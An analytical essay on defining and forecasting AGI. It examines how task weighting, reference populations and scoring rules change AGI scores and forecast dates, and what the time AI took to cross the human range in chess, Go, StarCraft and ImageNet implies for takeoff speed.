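Weighting the ten domains equally is also a choice, and Aguilera Briones says people should disclose it even though the psychological theory long predates the question of AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a standard list of sixteen human abilities and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They did so deliberately, to measure the mind and not the body. The standard list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, while the AGI definition counts them as two.

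The next table shows the totals under other weights. In the last row, both models get zero for the six physical and sensory abilities.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Double weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 35% | 66% |
| Double weight for the three memory domains | 25% | 50% |
| Long-term memory as one domain instead of two | 28% | 61% |
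| Six physical and sensory domains added | 17% | 36% |

GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 in every row, and no other weighting could change that, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains. But its distance from 100% varies a great deal with the weights, and people usually look to an AGI score for that distance. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

#### What a sum hides

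*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the domain scores together, because a very high score in one domain can hide a complete absence of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that an AI with a total of 90% but a zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than its total suggests. They even compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that is right, the lowest domain score, which is zero for GPT-5, would be a better summary than the sum.

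A geometric mean also penalises weak domains. But a single zero makes the mean zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, although GPT-5 is clearly better. If GPT-5 had earned 1 of the 10 percentage points available for storing memories, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 49%, and its ordinary total from 57% to 58%. Neither increase seems to reflect how much that small improvement would matter.

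### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI by human percentiles. They note that an earlier definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, is ambiguous about which tasks and which people. They propose that a percentile should cover only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare an AI's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

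An "Emerging" AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" AI reaches at least the 90th. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists the two highest levels as the 99th percentile and better than all humans. Morris and colleagues first called the 99th-percentile level "Virtuoso" and now call it "Exceptional".

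Comparing an AI only with skilled adults leaves out people who never learned the skill, but it is often unclear who counts as skilled. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 300 know the rules of chess, and 50 of those play in a club. An AI loses to ten of the club players and beats everyone else. Its rating depends on which group counts as skilled: Competent among club players (80th percentile), Expert among people who know the rules (97th percentile), or Exceptional among all adults (99th percentile).

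An AI has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks to get that level as its overall rating. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that ChatGPT and its rivals were already Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. They therefore rated these systems as Emerging AGI. These judgements were approximate, and they say a clear classification would need a standard set of tasks, which didn't exist.

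Without such a set, whether an AI meets the threshold on "most" tasks depends on how finely one divides the work, as the care home example showed. The rule also allows very uneven performance. An AI at the 50th percentile on 51% of tasks and useless at the rest would count as Competent AGI. It would fail Burnell and colleagues' test, which requires being above the median on all ten faculties, if its weak tasks made up even one faculty.

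*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Morris and colleagues have six levels for performance but only two for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of breadth, which would at least distinguish an AI that is good at half of all tasks from one that is good at nearly all of them.

### A profile or a single number

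Two of the four proposals produce an overall result, but none recommends publishing it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting all ten domain scores, and Morris and colleagues want developers to list the levels their models reach on different tasks.

A single number hides more in some comparisons than in others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated the abilities of several AI systems and found that they had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. All of them tended to be strongest at abilities such as factual memory and language, and weakest at abilities such as planning actions and understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. If AI systems differ mainly in overall level, one number ranks them against each other fairly well.

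A single number works much worse for comparing AI with people, because their profiles have different shapes. Most adults know far less than GPT-5 but can remember what they did last week. A profile is more useful because it shows both facts, and readers can focus on the abilities they need. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain tax rules can look mainly at knowledge and reading, while someone who wants a tutor to follow a child's progress for a year would see GPT-5's zero for storing memories.

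A profile of separate abilities often can't settle whether AI outperforms most people overall. If the AI is ahead on seven abilities and behind on three, the answer depends on how much weight each ability gets. A profile also describes abilities one at a time, while most jobs use several at once. An AI that does well on separate tests of planning and social cognition might still fail to plan a difficult meeting, because that requires anticipating how people will react while planning.

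Requiring the AI to be ahead on every faculty gives a definite answer without having to weight the faculties, but it makes the result more sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose an AI is above the median on all ten faculties, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly placing it below. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten results are right is about 60% (0.95^10). The least reliable tests would cause most of the mistakes, and those may well be the tests of learning and social cognition that researchers have yet to build.

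## How the wording of a forecast changes its date

The forecast date for AI outperforming people depends on the choice of tasks, people and scoring rule, and a different choice can move it by decades. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time, it used two different wordings to ask when machines would do everything better than people, and the two resulting dates were always more than fifty years apart.

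### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other asked when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

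As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. The date for occupations should be the same or earlier, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that outdo people at every task would also outdo them in every occupation.

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap |
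|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate every model from the past 21 months. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

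The 56-year gap is the smallest so far, but only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Respondents in 2024 expected to wait 18 years for every task and 74 for every occupation. The second wait is about four times as long as the first, as it was in 2023 (24 and 93 years).

#### How the survey produces a date

Grace and colleagues assigned questions to respondents at random. The tasks forecast combines answers from 1,714 people, and the occupations forecast combines answers from 774. With groups that large, it is very unlikely that most of the cautious researchers happened to get the occupations question.

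The survey also asked its questions in two forms. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the tasks question, both forms defined the event identically, but the 50% point was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second.

Grace and colleagues got the date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call 2047 the median answer, but the median can be a different year. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will do every task by 2040, a second gives a 40% chance by 2040 and 50% by 2045, and a third gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2100. The median of their 50% dates is 2045, but the averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040, because (100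 + 40 + 10)/3 = 50.

#### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio, the newest survey hasn't resolved it. Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions.

One possible reason for the gap is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the occupations question may have allowed for wars or bans. This probably explains little of the gap, because the dates for a 10% chance were also ten years apart (2027 and 2037), and few researchers in 2023 can have expected a major disruption within four years.

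The other difference is in the earlier questions. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents dated four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named and dated one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just given 2100 for one occupation can hardly give 2050 for all of them. The other group wasn't asked to think of the hardest task, so they may have pictured a typical one. This seems the more plausible explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking half of the tasks group to name the hardest task first.

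Some respondents may also have estimated the date of adoption, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misreads the survey this way when it says that the occupations estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can make this mistake, respondents in a hurry probably can too.

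However, adoption would have to be extremely slow to explain the 69-year gap. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go more or less unused for generations. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* dates the two stages separately, giving a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 and a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. That is one blogger's guess, and physical jobs could take longer, but a delay of this size would explain only a small part of the gap.

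A less flattering explanation, from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), is that most of the researchers had no settled view. Many worked on things like computer vision or robot arms and had perhaps never thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they made up a date on the spot, and small cues in the wording affected it. This fits the effect of the question's form rather well, and it means that neither 2047 nor 2116 should carry much weight as a considered expert judgement.

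Readers who want one date from the survey can't avoid the problem by pooling the questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible. The original analysis gave 50% by 2047 for tasks alone. Pooling can't explain the whole drop, because averaging that 50% equally with even 0% for occupations would give 25%. The reanalysis must also have changed how it combined individual answers, which is another choice that affects the date.

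### AGI in 2028, 2032 or 2050

Forecasts of AGI differ in their definitions even more than the two AI Impacts questions do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is much clearer than the OpenAI Charter's. It is also very demanding, because an AI that beat 99% of professionals in every desk job except translation, where it beat 85%, would not qualify.

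Metaculus, a website where users forecast events and build a track record, has two questions about AGI that list tests an AI must pass. In Alexander's summary, the easier one requires an AI to pass the SAT (the American university admission test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires it to answer questions on any subject at an expert level, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the AI to explain its choices to judges and to pass a Turing test, in which the judges try to tell it from a person in conversation.

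The next table compares the latest dates with those from AI Impacts. The Metaculus dates are from the site's question list of 26 July 2026, and the institute's are from its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | What AI has to do | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Pass the SAT, a Turing test and other tests | August 2028 |
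| Metaculus, harder question | Answer expert questions, build a Lego set, pass a Turing test and other tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
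| AI Impacts, occupations | Every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 |

The 22 years between the first date and the experts' 2050 reflect, at least partly, different definitions rather than disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Users of the same site answered both Metaculus questions, so the four years between those dates mostly reflect the definitions. The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, so the three years between their dates reflect different views about AI or different ways of making forecasts. Both kinds of difference contribute to the 18 years between Metaculus's harder question and the institute's experts. To separate them, someone would have to ask Metaculus users to forecast using the institute's definition, or ask the institute's panel to forecast using the Metaculus tests.

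A list of tests can be hard to satisfy because one AI has to pass all of them. If each of five tests has an 80% chance of being passed by a certain date, and those chances are independent, the chance that all five are passed is only 33%. The Lego set also makes the harder Metaculus question partly about robots, which the institute's definition mostly leaves out. An AI could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

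The institute's dates also assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and 2050 is the median date if it happens. This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

Asking what a panel will agree on is a practical way to settle a question that has no test, but the results are easy to misreport. Comments on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a correction to an earlier result. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI, but the institute had presented this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The two can be very different. If every expert were sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario,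 they would all give a zero chance that most of the panel would choose it.

With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said such a system exists, 24% expected one within two years, and 4% said it was impossible. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general. But the respondents disagreed about whether the definition had been met, although they could all try the same AI systems. Some of them presumably interpreted "a wide range" or "well-trained" more strictly than others did.

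### Comparing AI with experts who have limited time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, tried to avoid a single threshold by defining AGI relative to a length of time, t. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts. A 1-second AGI has to be better at things like recognising objects and answering trivia questions. A 1-hour AGI has to be better at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and most other white-collar tasks, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or supervising a large project. A 1-year AGI has to be better at basically everything. For superintelligence, Ngo adds a second number, n, for the size of the group of people that the AI has to beat.

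He chose experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. He thinks beating "most humans" at chess or coding is neither well defined nor very relevant. His definition still uses "most" twice, so a 1-hour AGI could lose to every expert on 49% of one-hour tasks.

A t-AGI is very different from an AI with a time horizon of t, despite the similar wording. In 2023, Ngo thought that AI systems were 1-second AGIs and guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which gives about 100 seconds in 2026. Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected growth to speed up and guessed 2,000 seconds. This spring, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours (57,600 seconds) or more. Treating the two measures as the same would make Ngo's guess look nearly 600 times too low and Kokotajlo's about 29 times too low.

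However, METR's horizon comes from technical tasks, mostly in software, and requires success on only half of them, whereas a t-AGI has to beat most experts on most kinds of cognitive work. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers 11.5 hours or less, and the best AI system completed only about 16% of all the projects to a client's standard. So current AI is probably not a 10-hour AGI, though it could well be far beyond a 100-second one. Ngo and Kokotajlo disagree about AI itself, since they used the same definition, but their estimates differ from METR's largely because METR measures something else.

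#### What the expert already knows

An expert's quick answer can depend on years of work. A commenter on Ngo's post notes that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, using intuitions he built over decades. The commenter had once spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar (a laser range-finder) would behave, and could then immediately list the consequences of a design change. None of that knowledge was on the internet for an AI to learn. In such cases, t is one second if the task is only to answer the question, but about 1.2 million seconds if the task includes two months of full-time learning.

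Ngo replied that a month of research on lidar is a one-month task, so only a 1-month AGI has to be able to do it. He argued that it is unfair to ask an AI about exactly the points one expert has studied, because the AI will know other things about lidar that the expert doesn't. The commenter suggested letting Witten choose a question that no AI could answer. Ngo answered that an AI could also choose a question that no person could answer in one second.

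Ngo's reply works for questions picked to show off one person's knowledge. It is weaker for ordinary jobs, where much of the work may depend on what someone has learned privately. An accountant who answers a client's question in a minute may be relying on five years of dealing with that client. METR has the same difficulty when it times freelancers who are new to a project, since the regular maintainers would probably be faster. The commenter suggested comparing AI with experts who know only what is written repeatedly on the internet. This would be fairer, but hardly anyone who employs an expert wants one with only that knowledge.

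#### Ngo's predictions for 2025

Ngo also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, and gave each a better than even chance. If he had given each a 60% chance and they were independent, he should have expected four to fail, and the chance of all ten coming true would have been 0.6%. A few failures therefore wouldn't show that he was wrong about the pace of progress.

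He considered predicting that AI would generate coherent 20-minute films, but settled on five minutes. If the film has to come from a single prompt, the prediction probably hadn't come true by August 2026. That month, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI forecasting, looked for a four-minute video with two characters and a reasonably coherent plot, and found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. The prediction may well have come true if a person is allowed to edit together short AI-generated clips.

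Ngo also predicted that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. Read literally, this prediction failed, because a single exception makes it false. For example, AI systems in the Remote Labor Index couldn't test a video game in real time, which an office worker could do for ten minutes. If Ngo had written "most tasks", the prediction might have been correct.

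He was more careful with his prediction that AI would beat any human at writing multi-step plans for the real world. When readers objected, he explained that he meant an average over many fields. For instance, AI would write better business plans than any one person could, averaged over all the companies that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey, but the best expert in each industry could still beat it in that industry. This makes clear that each person's results are averaged across fields before being compared with the AI's. The prediction would still be very expensive to check, since someone would have to write the plans and find out which ones worked.

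Ngo also listed things the best humans would still do better than AI at the end of 2025, including proving new theorems. That was probably right at the time, but in mid-2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers verified.

### When a forecaster scores the forecast

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions for the year. They came in five pairs, each with an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. The author scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

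Only one of the successes was completely clear. AI had to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got full marks on the whole exam. Four other verdicts took more judgement:

- The AI had to play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Fable finished one Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which isn't far from a child's time. Another Claude model took months to finish a different one. The author also compared the computing done by the AI with an estimate for a child's brain, which favoured the AI, and counted the prediction as achieved.
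- The AI had to organise a birthday party for about 20 guests. Fable thought this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, Sol thought it probably hadn't, and the author called it unclear.
- The AI had to write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. It had proved results that seemed good enough, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough in writing. The author had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".
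- The AI had to make a simple visual novel, a story game with choices, from a one-paragraph prompt. Games advertised as almost entirely AI-made were on sale, but people had probably done more than write one paragraph. The author leaned towards counting it.

The other five, including a wedding for 100 guests, hadn't happened. If the probabilities were right, AI should achieve about five of the ten tasks by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). In August, a strict judge would have counted two, Pokémon and the olympiad. A generous judge would have added the party, the paper and the visual novel, reaching five with more than four months left. AI could be somewhat behind the forecast by the strict count, but it is clearly ahead by the generous one. The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, which seems reasonable only if one accepts most of the generous verdicts.

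The birthday party also shows why a forecast should say whether AI must actually do something or only be able to do it. The AI Impacts survey counts an individual task as feasible if a leading lab that tried could get AI to do it within a year. The party would probably already count under that rule. A rule that requires a documented case would exclude it, perhaps only because nobody wanted to pay for the attempt.

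Even experts can disagree with a survey's scorers about what AI has already done. Alexander reports that three judges agreed that AI could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019, when a program beat a former champion. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Alexander takes this as a sign that they forecast badly, though some may have thought that AI would have to win the actual tournament. He also calls his scoring subjective, and one of his tables lists human-level speech transcription as achieved in 2022 while another lists it as not yet achieved.

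Choosing only tasks with a clear result would avoid these arguments but introduce a bias. Planned Obsolescence notes that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. A forecaster who used only olympiads and video games would probably overestimate how many things AI does better than people.

### A forecast that can be settled

Take the forecast "AI will soon be better than most bookkeepers". It can stay open for years, because each side can choose its own bookkeepers and tasks. A version that someone could settle might read: "In December 2028, an AI system that any small business can buy will outscore at least 60 of 100 British bookkeepers on the same 40 tasks." It would need these rules:

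- Task set: an accounting association draws 40 tasks at random from work that small businesses paid for in 2027. Each task counts in proportion to the hours it took.
- Reference population: the association picks the 100 people at random from bookkeepers with at least two years' experience, and pays them a bonus for high scores.
- Conditions: each person has a working week and their usual software, but no generative AI. The AI gets the same files and one attempt at each task, with no human help, and may cost no more than the average bookkeeper's pay for the week.
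- Scoring rule: two accountants decide whether a client could use each piece of work, without knowing who produced it. A third decides if they disagree.
- Aggregation rule: each score is the weighted share of tasks with usable work. The forecast is true if the AI's score is higher than the scores of at least 60 people.

The threshold is 60 because a random sample can be unusually weak. If the AI were better than exactly half of all bookkeepers, it would still beat at least 51 people in about 46% of such samples, but 60 or more in only about 3%.

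The test would be affordable. At £20 an hour, 100 people working 40 hours each would cost £80,000, plus the bonuses and the marking. The test would still leave out parts of the job, such as getting a missing receipt from a client, so a win for the AI wouldn't show that a business could do without its bookkeeper. The forecast also needs a rule that makes it void if nobody runs the test, because the lack of a test isn't evidence that the AI would have failed.

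## How wide the human range is, and what that implies for takeoff

A forecast that AI will be better than most bookkeepers leaves open how much later it will be better than all of them. The delay depends on the width of the human range (the gap in performance between the weakest and strongest people in a stated group) and on how fast AI moves through it. The same issue arises in debates about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. If AI crosses the human range in a week, people will have almost no experience with AI about as capable as themselves before they have to deal with AI that is much more capable.

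### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument for a fast crossing starts from two diagrams in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for many years, first draws intelligence as it looks in everyday life, with a "village idiot" at one end of a line and Einstein at the other. He then draws a line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, with a long stretch to the right of them. People usually take the argument to go like this:

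1. Human brains are nearly alike.
2. So the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small on the scale of possible minds.
3. So AI that reaches the village idiot's level will pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

Yudkowsky argues that human brains are nearly alike by pointing out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, replied that mice have these parts too. By that standard, even a mouse is very close to Einstein. A list of shared parts therefore can't show that the village idiot is closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee, although other measures, such as the number of neurons, might.

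How small the gap looks also depends on how far the scale extends. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky had been imagining planet-sized computers at that end. On a scale that long, the differences between people look small, but AI could still take a long time to cross them.

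The essay doesn't predict how long this would take, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in a talk quoted on a page from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. He says AI will need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and more again to reach the village idiot's. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives dates for a similar progression. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

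AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes that similar brains imply similar performance. Runners' bodies are also nearly alike, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Similar designs also don't make a performance gap easy for engineers to close. A brain-dead person's brain can have much the same structure as anyone else's, but an engineer who has built a machine that can't think is not close to building one that can.

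The same page explains why people would differ in ability even if intelligence were very hard to improve. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so at any time people carry different numbers of them. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't show the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it. If this is right, the differences between people are weak evidence of how much work it takes to get an AI from one human level to another.

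### How long AI took to cross the range

A more direct approach is to look at tasks where AI has already gone from weak to strong human performance. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Katja Grace, the AI Impacts surveys' lead author, found that this took about four decades in chess and two in backgammon. She concluded that general AI would probably also need some time to get from the level of the least capable workers to that of AI researchers. AI Impacts (2020) later published estimates for more tasks. The table adds its earlier estimate for draughts.

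| Task | Lower endpoint | Upper endpoint | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than any person | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Someone who has just learned to play, 1998 | Beat a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
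| ImageNet (recognising what a photograph shows) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

AI did not cross the human range in moments, or even months, on any of these five tasks. But four of the five are games, and Grace acknowledged in 2015 that board games might be exceptions. The programs were also each built for one task, so they are only indirect evidence about a general system.

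Some of the endpoints are also uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives 2017 as a reasonable date for AI passing the best human, but doesn't treat AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, as proof that it was the better player. The date relies on a later version, which won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If the earlier version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one should win more than half.

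The StarCraft estimate is weaker. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. AlphaStar's opponent in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's professional standings, and AlphaStar would have looked weaker if it had been limited to human speed. The two endpoints also come from different games, since AlphaStar played StarCraft II. That game came out in 2010, so the crossing in StarCraft II alone can't have taken more than about eight years.

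AI Impacts also gives evidence from outside AI that the human range is wide. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people were presumably already better than average at research or mathematics, so the whole population would vary more. But AI Impacts warns that such differences may come from training or motivation as well as general ability.

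### What happens with other endpoints

The chess estimate covers the range from a beginner rated about 800 to a level above the best human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the highest human rating as 2,882. If programs had gained the 2,082 points between 800 and that record at a steady pace over 49 years, they would have gained about 42 a year. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives 1,800 as the rating of a strong club player. At that pace, programs would take about 25 years to go from 1,800 to the human record, and about four years to reach it from the level of a grandmaster rated 2,700.

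The record for personal computers also shows a shorter crossing from a higher starting point. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives a rating of 1,631 for the leading program of 1984 and says that a personal computer had surpassed human level by 2005. Larger machines were ahead of personal computers throughout this period. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so even the end date of the crossing shifts by eight years depending on which computers count.

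Between 2010 and 2015, the best AI on ImageNet went from making more errors than any of five untrained people to making fewer than a trained one. The task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses from a list of 1,000 categories that includes many breeds of dog. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried it and had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. An annotator who had studied the categories had an error rate of 5.1%. The best AI's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012, about 6.7% in 2014 and 4.5% in 2015.

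| Task | Lower endpoint | Upper endpoint | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, all computers | Beginner, rated 800 | Better than any person | About 49 years |
| Chess, personal computers | Club player, rated 1,631, in 1984 | Better than any person, by 2005 | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Weakest of the five untrained people (26% errors) | Trained annotator | 3 to 4 years |
| ImageNet | Median of the five (19% errors) | Trained annotator | 3 years |
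| ImageNet | Best of the five (11% errors) | Trained annotator | 1 to 2 years |

The top of the human range for ImageNet is probably set too low for a comparison with chess. Few people practise sorting photographs, so nobody knows how well a talented person would do after as many years of training as a chess champion. If such a person had an error rate of only 2%, AI would have needed more than three years to pass them.

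AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in Go if the range starts at a beginner, but only about six months if it starts at the weakest professional. Alexander used Go as an example in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). In September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

Choosing a beginner as the lower endpoint also mixes training with talent. Most of the difference between a Go beginner and a champion comes from practice, whereas the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in natural ability. If everyone trained at Go for ten years, the human range would be much narrower and AI would have crossed it faster. The AI Impacts estimates therefore don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about brains, but they do count against the prediction that AI will go from beginner to expert level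 almost at once. That prediction matters more to a business that employs beginners and experts.

### Why the crossings might have been slow

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, so Grace's data puzzled him. He thinks harmful mutations may explain why people differ, but don't solve the main problem. A mouse and an average person still seem to differ far more than an average person and Einstein do, so AI ought to get from average to Einstein much faster than from mouse to average.

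Perhaps people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. Alexander compares this to a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it only runs Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be very slow. A weak chess player might be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has learned to use the parts that recognise patterns. Most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads for a similar reason. This theory predicts that people's abilities fall in a narrow range on tasks that suit the brain, such as recognising objects and steering around them. But in 2017, Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.

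Another possibility is that AI is rarely at a human level in any particular part of a task. A self-driving car can have much faster reflexes than any driver and be much worse at dealing with ice or an animal on the road. Averaged together, these abilities might put it between a bad driver and a good one for years. Alexander thinks this happens but finds it surprising that the average would land inside the human range so often. A commenter on his post suggested that part of the reason may be that people mostly hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning.

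Alexander finds a truly wide human range the explanation most consistent with the data. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach 20 and kept improving at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, including 37 or 38 between the village idiot and Einstein. But he made these numbers up, and real measurements don't settle the matter. The encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of 5 against 3), but the gap from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2).

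A wide range wouldn't necessarily make takeoff slow. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, so Alexander worries that once a system has a certain level of general intelligence, adding more resources might be enough to make it far more intelligent. Chess programs didn't work like that, but Grace's 2015 post gives a rough reason to think that a more brain-like AI might. Each doubling of hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 rating points stronger. For people, she estimated about 300 points per doubling of brain size, in these steps:

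- The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations.
- Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so a doubling goes with a rise in intelligence of about two standard deviations.
- Two standard deviations of intelligence might be worth about 300 points at chess.

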